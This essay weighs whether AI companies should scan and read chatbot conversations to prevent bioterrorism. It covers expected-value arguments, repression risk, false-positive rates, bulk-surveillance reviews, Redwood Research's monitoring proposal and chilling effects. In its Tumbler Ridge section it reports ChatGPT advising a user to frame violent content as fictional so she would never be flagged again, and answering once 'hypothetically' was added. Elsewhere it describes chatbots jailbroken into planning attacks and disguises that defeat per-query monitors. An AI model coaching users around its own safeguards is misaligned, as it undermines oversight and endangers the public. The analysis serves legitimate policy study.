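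The experts' agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that people judge such dangers largely by intuitions from their own field, so an economist and a security expert may disagree before either has looked at any evidence. Specialists can also be confidently wrong about something new. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Biosecurity experts may share assumptions, which would make their forecasts less independent than they look, although the superforecasters on the first panel gave similar answers.

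Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires a single probability for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to the theory. Even the middle half of the second panel's forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year.

Suppose that reading conversations removes 1% of the risk, that an epidemic kills 1.4 million people, and that preventing a death is worth $8.75 million. Reading is then worth about 0.6 cents a year to each of a billion users at the lower estimate, and about $1.20 at the higher one. If it costs the average user 10 cents a year, it is worth doing only at the higher estimate.

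A company could average the two estimates. If it thinks they are equally likely, the annual risk is about 0.5% and reading passes. Reading would fail only if the company were more than 92% sure of the lower estimate. Someone who opposes reading because the risk is uncertain therefore needs considerable confidence that the danger is small, since uncertainty alone is not a reason to treat the risk as zero.

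Averaging is vulnerable because the highest estimates have the most influence. If one forecaster out of 100 answered 50%, that answer would add half a percentage point to the average, enough for reading conversations to pass the test even if everyone else said zero. This resembles Pascal's mugging, with an extreme probability in place of an extreme promise. The median avoids the problem, but it also ignores the highest answers when they are right.

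A more cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This seems to favour reading conversations if an epidemic is the only catastrophe considered. If reading could itself lead to a catastrophe, the rule might favour leaving conversations alone.

It seems more sensible to prefer measures that a company can reverse and that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. If the danger turned out to be slight, a narrow scan for pathogen enhancement would have intruded on users much less than broad human review. The company could also let the scan lapse after a year or two unless new evidence supported it, which researchers can look for by repeating laboratory trials with newer models. Bostrom's warning that surveillance takes years to build is less of an objection here, because AI companies already have the software and reviewers.

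### Repression as an opposing catastrophe

People who take small chances of disaster seriously also have to consider the disasters that reading conversations might help cause. The most serious is durable repression, in which a government uses records of what people ask and think to find its opponents and stay in power for decades. This is the strongest objection within expected-value reasoning, because it uses the same method and adds a harm that the argument leaves out.

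Suppose that a policy of reading saves 120 lives a year on average, as it would if it removed 1% of the added risk. Suppose also that durable repression would be as bad as 14 million deaths, perhaps because it would take away a tenth of the value of life for 140 million people. The whole benefit disappears if the policy raises the annual chance of repression by:

120 ÷ 14,000,000 = about 0.0000086

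This is about one in 117,000. A rise of less than one in 100,000 a year would therefore cancel the policy's entire benefit, even without counting the loss of privacy or the running costs.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much reading conversations changes the chance of repression, and there is no agreed way to compare repression with death. The increase in the chance of repression needed to cancel the policy's benefit would be a tenth as large if repression were ten times as bad, and ten times as large if the policy saved ten times as many lives.

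Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff could badly distort this comparison. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, a company would count its one in 12,000 chance of preventing an epidemic but not its one in 117,000 chance of causing repression. Reading conversations would then appear to save an expected 120 lives a year, although its expected harm would be just as large.

The company also can't assume that the two dangers cancel out just because both are hard to estimate. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes a similar point about tiny chances of infinite value, saying it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they always balanced exactly. Here, how the dangers compare depends on how the monitoring is designed. One company's scan for pathogen enhancement, which keeps only flagged text, would give a repressive government little it could use, whereas a law requiring every provider to store all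 conversations would give it a searchable record of what much of the population had been thinking about.

Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system that governments build and hold in reserve, and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that such a system would be hard to dismantle and could fall into the hands of people acting out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

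Bostrom has three replies. Careful design could reduce the risk, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system and showing each official only the information they need. A well-meaning project started in calm times might prevent a worse one started in a crisis. Finally, some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction. This last reply holds only if the protection is large enough to outweigh the added risk, and the worked example shows how easily a modest benefit can fail to do so.

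Bostrom's point about crises is more persuasive, because one catastrophe could lead to the other. He expects that if attackers destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing 100 innocent people for every real plotter. An epidemic started with a chatbot's help might create similar pressure to monitor everyone. A narrow scan that prevented the epidemic would also prevent that pressure, which would count in the policy's favour.

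In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces many of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so expanding surveillance could add to the danger it was meant to reduce. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade.

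In Righetti's model, the chance of an epidemic is roughly proportional to the number of people who attempt one. If reading conversations removed 1% of the added risk but the resentment it caused increased attempts by 1%, the policy would do no good. A novel can make this effect vivid without showing how common it is. A narrow scan seems unlikely to turn many people into terrorists, but the argument is more plausible for surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes.

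Nielsen shares the worry about living under "Big Brother". But given how much Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency know about people, he is surprised by how little harm they seem to have done to individuals. He doesn't regard them as models, but he thinks their record makes it worth asking whether someone could design surveillance that stops catastrophes and still protects freedom.

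That record suggests that holding large amounts of personal data doesn't quickly lead to repression, but it can't rule out a risk as small as the one in the example. Even if the annual chance of durable repression were 100 times the break-even figure, there would be about a 98% chance of seeing none in 20 years.

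## Whether reading conversations would prevent a catastrophe

The break-even figures for privacy and repression are both based on the assumption that reading conversations would remove some share of the risk of an epidemic. Reading can stop an attack only if the attacker uses a chatbot that a company monitors, software flags the conversation, a reviewer recognises the danger, and the company or the police stop the attacker in time. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, reading would stop one attacker in 16. It would do little about accidents, which Parry and colleagues included with deliberate attacks when they asked forecasters about human-caused outbreaks.

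### How many innocent people a scan flags

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning to start an epidemic. The base rate, the share of users planning the harm, is then one in ten million. Scanning software detects 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (the false positives). A second filter, perhaps a slower and more capable AI model, then keeps 90% of the flagged plotters and 1% of the false positives.

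| Group | Plotters | Innocent people | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first scan | 90 | About 1 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Left after the second filter | 81 | About 10,000 | 1 in 124 |

Employees would read the conversations of everyone in the last row, and fewer than 1% of those people would be guilty.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how many plotters there are, and a 90% detection rate is generous when some of them will try to hide. The example also assumes that the second filter makes different mistakes from the first, but a virologist whose work resembles a weapons project could set off both for the same reason. If the second filter kept 10% of innocent people instead of 1%, employees would read the conversations of 100,000 of them, and fewer than one person in 1,000 would be a plotter.

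Whether such a low yield is acceptable depends on how much harm each plotter could do. Most of the 100 would probably fail. In Righetti's model, capable AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1%, and each attack has a 20% chance of causing one, which implies one serious attack every 20 years. If employees read the conversations of 10,000 innocent people a year, they would read 200,000 people's conversations for every serious attack. But an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, so each attack would kill 500,000 on average. Even if reading stopped only 1% of these attacks, it would save one life for every 40 innocent people whose conversations employees read.

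So a low yield doesn't defeat the expected-value argument for human review, but it is a bigger problem for referring people to the police. If the company referred everyone in the last row, it would report about 123 innocent people for each plotter, so reviewers would have to narrow the group much further.

Anthropic has published the results of one real search of AI conversations. From May 2025 to April 2026, its software for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all but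 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations whose content might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

If the 62 transcripts came from 62 different people, the model flagged about one contractor in 800, close to the 0.1% in the example. If only one person in ten million is a plotter, it is not surprising that Anthropic found none among 50,000 people. The result also can't show how many dangerous conversations the model missed.

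The gap itself is more troubling, since calculations like the one in the table assume that the software is running. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flagged conversations, so nobody was looking at them for eleven months. The discovery made Anthropic think it more likely that it had other, similar problems it did not know about.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of a company examining a future killer's conversations preceded the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the future shooter described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the account. About a dozen employees knew of it, and some wanted to contact the police. Mother Jones (2026) reported that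 company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (DW, 2026).

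*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by 30 people who were present at the shooting. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers recognised the danger and their superiors ignored them, so better-trained reviewers would not have changed the outcome.

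The police already knew a good deal about the shooter. Officers had visited her home several times over several years because of concerns about her mental health, and had taken her for assessment more than once, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In 2023 they came after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. The two guns police believe she used in the killings were not among those seized, and investigators did not know where the main one used at the school came from.

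A report from OpenAI would therefore have added to what the police already knew about a troubled person. It might still have helped, because Canadian police can seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to think someone is dangerous, and a judge can then ban that person from having guns for up to five years. But nobody has established whether the guns were in the house eight months before the attack. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that the police have often failed to respond properly to reports of this kind.

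The ban achieved little. The shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist found conversations in which she told ChatGPT what had happened to the first account, and it advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that she would "never get flagged again". The journalist also found that when ChatGPT refused a request about an attack on a college campus, she added the word "hypothetically" and got an answer. In November 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covered a further allegation that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling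 and using 3D-printed weapon accessories.

At Tumbler Ridge, detection may have worked for the user's first account, with only judgment failing, but OpenAI has not answered questions about whether its software ever flagged the second. If it didn't, detection failed for months after the company had already identified the user as dangerous. If it did, either nobody acted on the flag or the response was not enough.

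It is also unclear how bad the original judgment was. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* that engineers and content moderators made an assessment that calls for a forensic psychologist, who is trained to distinguish violent thoughts from intent. But Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that the company's approach "sounds quite reasonable", although reporting the user would have been better in hindsight.

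Part of Geist's argument is that everyone can now see the flagged user who went on to kill, but not the others who wrote similar things and hurt nobody. We don't know how many others there were, so we can't tell how many people OpenAI would have had to report to include her. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. On its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI says it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but it gives no figure for referrals over violence.

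A second case suggests that reviewers can misjudge a serious flag. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman whose former boyfriend had stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. The police later arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, human review made the outcome worse, because the software alone would have kept him off ChatGPT.

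The Tumbler Ridge shooting is weak evidence about whether reading conversations would prevent an attack with a pathogen. The shooter wrote openly about violence, had a history with the police and needed only guns. Someone enhancing a virus might have no police record and might ask only technical questions, which would make the danger harder to recognise. But the work could also take months, giving a company more time to notice and the police more time to investigate.

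### Users who asked about biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make biological weapons and poisons. Their questions included how to engineer measles to resist vaccines, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Some users received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI's employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Biology and counterterrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges considered some answers accurate enough to use in a mass-casualty attack.

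OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, and US law did not require it to. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

In these cases, OpenAI identified the users but did not make a referral, the step most likely to stop a determined attacker. Suspending a user doesn't remove instructions they already have or stop them from using another chatbot. A referral would at least have let someone check whether the user had a laboratory or had ordered materials.

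Nobody has publicly linked any of these users to an attack. They may all have been curious, testing the chatbot's limits or incapable of following the instructions, but one of them could still be preparing an attack. There were only a few hundred of them, compared with 10,000 people in the worked example, so investigators could probably have made basic checks on them all. That makes it harder to defend reporting none of them, although many would have been harmless and some would have suffered from the suspicion.

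### Plots that reading has stopped

Referrals have led to arrests over planned murders. In March 2026 a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and he recorded the places she often went. Police arrested him after OpenAI reported the conversation, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He pleaded guilty, and although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

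In Brazil, a ChatGPT alert that reached the FBI led to the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer who had planned to kill his eight-year-old son, according to a Croatian article (Barić, 2026, *ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik*). A Turkish article apparently about the same man says that over two months he had told ChatGPT about this plan and about plans for an attack (Uçar, 2026, *ChatGPT'ye öyle şeyler yazdı ki, FBI devreye girdi!*).

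These cases show that software can find a dangerous conversation, a reviewer can recognise it and the police can act in time. Reading may well have saved lives in both cases, though nobody can know whether either man would have killed anyone. But both men had said they meant to kill, and a careful bioterrorist would avoid saying so.

No publicly confirmed case shows that reading AI conversations stopped a plot to start an epidemic. This is only slight evidence against the practice. If serious attacks occur once every 20 years, the chance of at least one in the past two years is about 10%, so there has probably been nothing to stop. A government might also keep a foiled plot secret.

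### Two official reviews of bulk surveillance

Intelligence agencies have been searching large datasets for terrorists much longer than AI companies have. Two official reviews, both conducted with access to classified material, reached different conclusions about how well this works.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported on a programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records gave the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation or directly helped discover an unknown plot. Over seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members recommended ending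 the programme.

The UK's Bulk Powers Review of 2016 was more favourable. David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of the country's terrorism laws, and his team examined four powers using about 60 case studies from the intelligence agencies. He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications and acquiring communications records in bulk, and for holding large sets of personal data. He thought the case for hacking devices in bulk was distinct but not yet proven. He also found that other methods, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous or less effective.

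The reviews differ partly because the American board and Anderson applied different tests. The board examined one programme and looked for terrorism cases that would have ended differently without it. The FBI could already obtain a suspect's phone records by ordinary legal means, so the programme added little. Anderson considered a wider range of work, including defence against cyberattacks, and counted bulk data as useful when it helped agencies understand a threat or respond faster. He did not judge whether the powers were proportionate.

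Both reviews could therefore be right, because bulk data may often help agencies that already have a lead but seldom reveal a plot nobody suspected. An AI company looking for a plotter among a billion users is attempting the harder task of finding an unsuspected plot, on which the American programme had the poorer record.

However, phone records are a poor guide to what someone intends, while a request for help with pathogen enhancement is itself a reason to look closer. Later in 2014, the same board judged another programme valuable against terrorism. It collected the content of communications, but only those of particular foreigners the agencies had targeted. Its success is better evidence for reading what people write once there is a reason to look at them than for searching everyone.

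### Catching early attempts

An AI company has an advantage that the phone-record programme lacked, because someone who needs a chatbot's help to make a weapon may have to ask hundreds of times, and each request gives the company another chance to notice. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this to argue that monitoring can work even when refusals fail. In the scheme it describes, software would examine every query and people would read the most suspicious 0.1%. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would permanently ban the user and refer the case to the FBI.

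The software doesn't have to be very reliable. If each harmful query has only a 5% chance of reaching a human reader, the chance that a plotter gets through 100 of them unnoticed is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = about 0.6%

The company would therefore catch 99.4% of plotters before they finished. This would be valuable because chatbots sometimes help plotters instead of refusing. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that US government investigators posing as members of the public got four popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help plan a deadly bombing and sabotage of the power grid.

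The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that each query has an independent chance of being detected. Suppose one plotter in 20 writes carelessly and the software always catches him, while the other 19 have found a disguise that always works. The average detection rate is still 5% per query, but the company catches only 5% of plotters, however many queries they send. The Tumbler Ridge shooter learned to use such a disguise from the chatbot.

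Redwood's proposal includes defences against attackers who try to trick the monitoring software. Different AI models would check each query, some seeing only part of it, so one trick would be less likely to get past them all. The company would ban anyone it caught attempting a jailbreak, which would leave attackers few chances to practise. It would also hire biologists and AI experts to try to send about 50 harmful queries without being caught. These tests would show whether the software can detect a skilled attacker, which the contractor search and the record of arrests cannot show.

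The number of queries matters as much as the detection rate. If a plotter needed only three queries, the company would catch him 14% of the time. The post describes this as a possible weak point, and a reader commented that a model better than human experts might give dangerous help in a handful of replies. The post used Claude 2 and GPT-4 as examples, and today's models are far more capable, so the assumption that a plotter would need hundreds of queries needs new evidence.

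Repeated checks also catch more innocent people. If the software randomly selected 0.1% of harmless queries for reading, a scientist who sent 100 would have about a 10% chance of having at least one read. The post would limit this problem by offering advanced biology help through a separate service for users who prove their identity, while the ordinary model would get little training on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, so selecting 0.1% of them would flag more than 2.5 million daily. The argument therefore supports closely monitoring a small group of verified users, but not having people read conversations across a general chatbot.

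### Models that nobody monitors

Redwood acknowledges that its proposal does nothing about models that people can download and run on computers they own or rent. The best of these are only months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers.

If the same gap holds in biology, an attacker willing to wait can eventually get help as good as today's best from a downloadable model, without anyone watching. But a developer could make such a model weaker in biology by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Once a downloadable model is good enough to help make a weapon, reading conversations with newer models won't take that help away.

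Monitoring is unlikely to drive all dangerous people to unmonitored services, because many of them don't take even simple precautions. After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, she kept using ChatGPT. The Decoder mentions a study that found terrorist groups using every major chatbot, jailbreaking them where necessary. Running a large model privately also takes money and some technical skill. The people most likely to stay on monitored services are therefore the least careful and least skilled, who are also the least likely to succeed in making a pathogen.

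Some users are hard to monitor even on the companies' own services. Mother Jones reported in April 2026 that more than nine million people used ChatGPT through business accounts. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source called them "a total blind spot" because companies sell them by promising to examine conversations only in exceptional circumstances. A scientist with access to a laboratory may well have such an account through her employer.

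### How much chatbots help novices

If chatbots give unskilled attackers little practical help, they add little risk for monitoring to remove. The best direct evidence on how much they help is still the Active Site trial, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The novices had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce adeno-associated virus, which is not known to cause disease. Those with AI did no better than those with only the internet.

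The percentages correspond to about four successes in the AI group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helps moderately or hinders. Participants also received the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But most of the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success at these tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus, so the result is probably relevant to more dangerous work.

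Newer evidence mostly concerns the information AI can provide, not what people can do with it. The Wall Street Journal's findings have this limitation because an expert can confirm that instructions are accurate without showing that a novice could carry them out. Some scientists cautioned that making a viable virus also takes equipment and repeated laboratory practice, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

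If novices gain little from chatbots, skilled users become the greater concern, and they are harder to tell apart from legitimate scientists. But reading conversations could help prevent an attack even if the chatbot gave no practical help, because the user may still write about what he is planning and the police could then stop him.

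## What people lose when their conversations are scanned or read

Even if reading conversations prevents some attacks, nearly everyone it affects will be innocent. Employees open few conversations, so most of these people will only have theirs scanned by software. How much people lose in total therefore depends heavily on whether they lose anything when software scans a conversation and doesn't flag it.

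### Computers, dogs and contraband

In a 2005 Washington Post article defending the NSA's surveillance, Richard Posner argued that a computer cannot invade privacy because it is not a sentient being. He thought that scanning by computer even protects privacy, since it keeps most private data from reaching an intelligence officer.

The US Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), it held that letting a trained dog sniff a traveller's suitcase was not a search, because the sniff reveals only whether the suitcase contains narcotics and nobody has to open it. *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a car stopped for speeding. The majority said that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, so a method that reveals only contraband takes away nothing the law protects. It contrasted the dog with a heat sensor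 aimed at a house, which can also reveal lawful and intimate activity.

The comparison with dogs works best for hash-matching, because hash-matching finds only files already known to be illegal. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued produced 2,018.

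A scan for pathogen enhancement can't work like hash-matching, because there is no list of forbidden sentences to match against. A question about how a virus spreads is usually lawful, so software that flags one normally exposes a lawful conversation, as the heat sensor might. Justice Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, objected that the infallible dog is a legal fiction, and cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. Software looking for a handful of plotters among a billion people would do worse. In the earlier worked example, more than 99% of the people still flagged after two filters were innocent.

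The security writer Bruce Schneier has pointed out that people don't mind undressing in front of a dog because it won't remember the details and can't tell anyone, whereas a computer can store the details and pass them on. Posner is right that software feels no curiosity about what it scans, but the user's main concern is probably what reaches a person afterwards.

### Access and control

Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means to lose privacy. On the access account, a person loses privacy when someone else actually sees or learns something about her. On the control account, which draws on the work of the legal scholar Alan Westin, she loses it when she can no longer decide who learns what about her.

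Kevin Macnish, who defends the access account, imagines leaving his diary in a café and returning to find it in front of a stranger. He had no control over who read it while he was away, and he had good reason to worry, but he thinks his privacy is intact if the stranger never opened it. Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar point in 1975 about a neighbour who invents a device for looking through walls. She thought the neighbour violates nobody's right to privacy until he points it at someone's house.

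A defender of the control account can answer that the worry is part of the loss. If the stranger held on to the diary for two years and promised to open it only for a good reason, most people would feel they had lost something, even if the stranger kept the promise.

If software scans a conversation but never flags it, the access account implies that the user keeps her privacy, because no person learned anything. The main loss on this account comes from human review. The control account implies that she lost some privacy when the company stored her words in a form its staff could open, unless she had validly agreed to this. On this account, scanning makes her position only slightly worse.

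The philosopher Leonhard Menges has proposed a version of the control account closer to Macnish's conclusion. On his view, a person has the right kind of control as long as information about her reaches others only through her own choices. A stored conversation that nobody opens hasn't reached anyone, so the user keeps her privacy until an employee reads it.

Even if the access account is correct, a company may still wrong users by exposing them to risk. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if he hits none of them. Macnish accepts that collecting data can be objectionable for reasons other than lost privacy, such as the danger of abuse.

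Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* argues that surveillance by algorithm is still surveillance, because the filters examine everything to some degree and pick out whatever looks suspicious. A scan could therefore affect people it never flags, since a user who doesn't know what sets off the software may avoid a subject altogether.

### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

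Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. They had an unusual chance to measure this effect in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents showed that the agency was obtaining data from large internet companies, including Google and Microsoft.

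*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures. Searches for terms that independent raters had judged sensitive fell by about 5%. Priceonomics noted that Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did.

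StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) accepted that the United States had seen a small but definite fall in searches likely to interest the government, while searches in general were increasing. It said some press coverage wildly exaggerated this by claiming that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The study had no true control group, because the news could have affected everyone. Google supplied only relative figures, and some people may have typed the same words into another search engine.

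The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tried to overcome some of these problems in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He took keywords about terrorism from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and found 48 matching Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He compared their monthly page views before and after June 2013, using 32 months of data covering more than 81 million views. The articles' combined average fell from about 2.8 million views a month to 2.2 million, a drop of 19%.

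Comparing average readership before and after an event can mislead if readership was already changing. Penney therefore used segmented regression, which fits one trend line to the months before the event and another to the months after. This method measures the sudden jump between the lines and the change in slope. He also looked at articles that people had less reason to avoid.

| Articles | Estimated change in June 2013 |
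|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles that raters considered most sensitive | 26% fall |
| Articles about domestic security agencies | 19% fall, not statistically significant |
| Articles about infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% fall, not statistically significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% fall |

Much of the fall in reading of Wikipedia's terrorism articles may have had nothing to do with surveillance, because Wikipedia traffic fell generally. Subtracting that general fall leaves a drop of 11 percentage points. Traffic to the terrorism articles fell seven points more than traffic to the security articles and 24 points more than traffic to the infrastructure articles. A further correction to the model reduced the fall for security articles to 7% but left the fall for terrorism articles at about 25%, which supports Penney's interpretation that surveillance deterred readers.

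The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. When Penney included that article, total views dropped in June 2013 but then kept growing at about the same rate as before. When he excluded it, views rose by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward. He had good reasons to exclude it, but a conclusion about lasting changes in what people read shouldn't depend so much on one article.

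Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA in 2015. Penney (2018), an expert witness in the case, presented his findings in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* as evidence of a statistically significant chilling effect. The opposing expert, Salzberg (2019), argued in *Second Salzberg Declaration* that adding up the views of many articles produced spurious results and that the model left out other influences on readership. For example, terrorists bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, so some of the fall in views that June may have been interest returning to normal. Salzberg also objected that the model couldn't isolate the effect of the particular NSA programme at issue, and said that views in later years were at about the same level as in 2012 to 2014.

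Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from one to five. He considered this notable because it was higher than the answers to his other questions, but it is below the midpoint of three, so the typical respondent leaned slightly towards reading the article anyway.

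Other researchers found less evidence of a chilling effect. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, and found that people changed their behaviour after the disclosures but soon returned to their old habits. A German experiment on embarrassing disclosures also found little sign of a chilling effect. Together, the studies make a modest and immediate effect likely, but they don't establish how long it lasted.

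### What chatbot users know

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of chatbots. Google searches from 2013 are an uncertain guide to how chatbot users would behave, because users may worry less about a company's own staff than about a spy agency. But chatbot conversations reveal far more than a few search terms, so users may have more reason to hold back.

In a 2025 survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. According to Cheon and colleagues, the study also found that whether users accepted disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. Employee review of a flagged conversation may meet neither condition. Yet nearly half of the people surveyed had discussed their health with ChatGPT, so people evidently have these conversations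 even when they consider them sensitive.

Complaints on social media are another source of evidence. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find about 575,000 posts about harms from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They identified several kinds of privacy violation that broader lists of AI harms overlook, and found growing concern about AI agents that act on a user's behalf. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and the posts can't show what people decided not to ask a chatbot.

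People may speak freely because they don't mind being read, or because they don't know they can be. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the woman arrested in Florida in September 2026 apparently didn't know that employees could read her chats. If many users also don't know, the chilling effect may be small only because companies haven't made human review obvious.

Clearly warning users that their conversations may be read would make their consent more meaningful and satisfy part of the proportionality test, but it would probably also make more of them hold back. If users don't know about the reading, a company can't fairly cite its small effect on them as proof that they don't object.

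A rough calculation shows how much a modest effect could matter. Suppose that each of a billion users would ask ten sensitive questions a year, about an illness, a crime or a marriage, and that the possibility of human review stops 5% of these questions:

1,000,000,000 × 10 × 0.05 = 500 million unasked questions a year

On Righetti's figures, reading conversations would be worth about $1 billion a year if it removed 1% of the added risk of an epidemic. The unasked questions would cancel this benefit if they were worth an average of $2 each. Many would be worth less, and some people would find the answer elsewhere, but someone who decided not to describe a chest pain could lose far more. The 5% comes from searches about different things, so the example shows only that a chilling effect too small for most users to notice could decide whether reading is worthwhile.

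### Arrest

Some losses fall on only a few people but can be severe. Under the statute in the Florida case, a written threat is a second-degree felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The court appointed a public defender and set the woman's arraignment for 2 November, according to Constantin. News organisations published her name within days. Sheriff Carmine Marceno defended the arrest, saying that police have to take such threats seriously and that users "are never truly anonymous".

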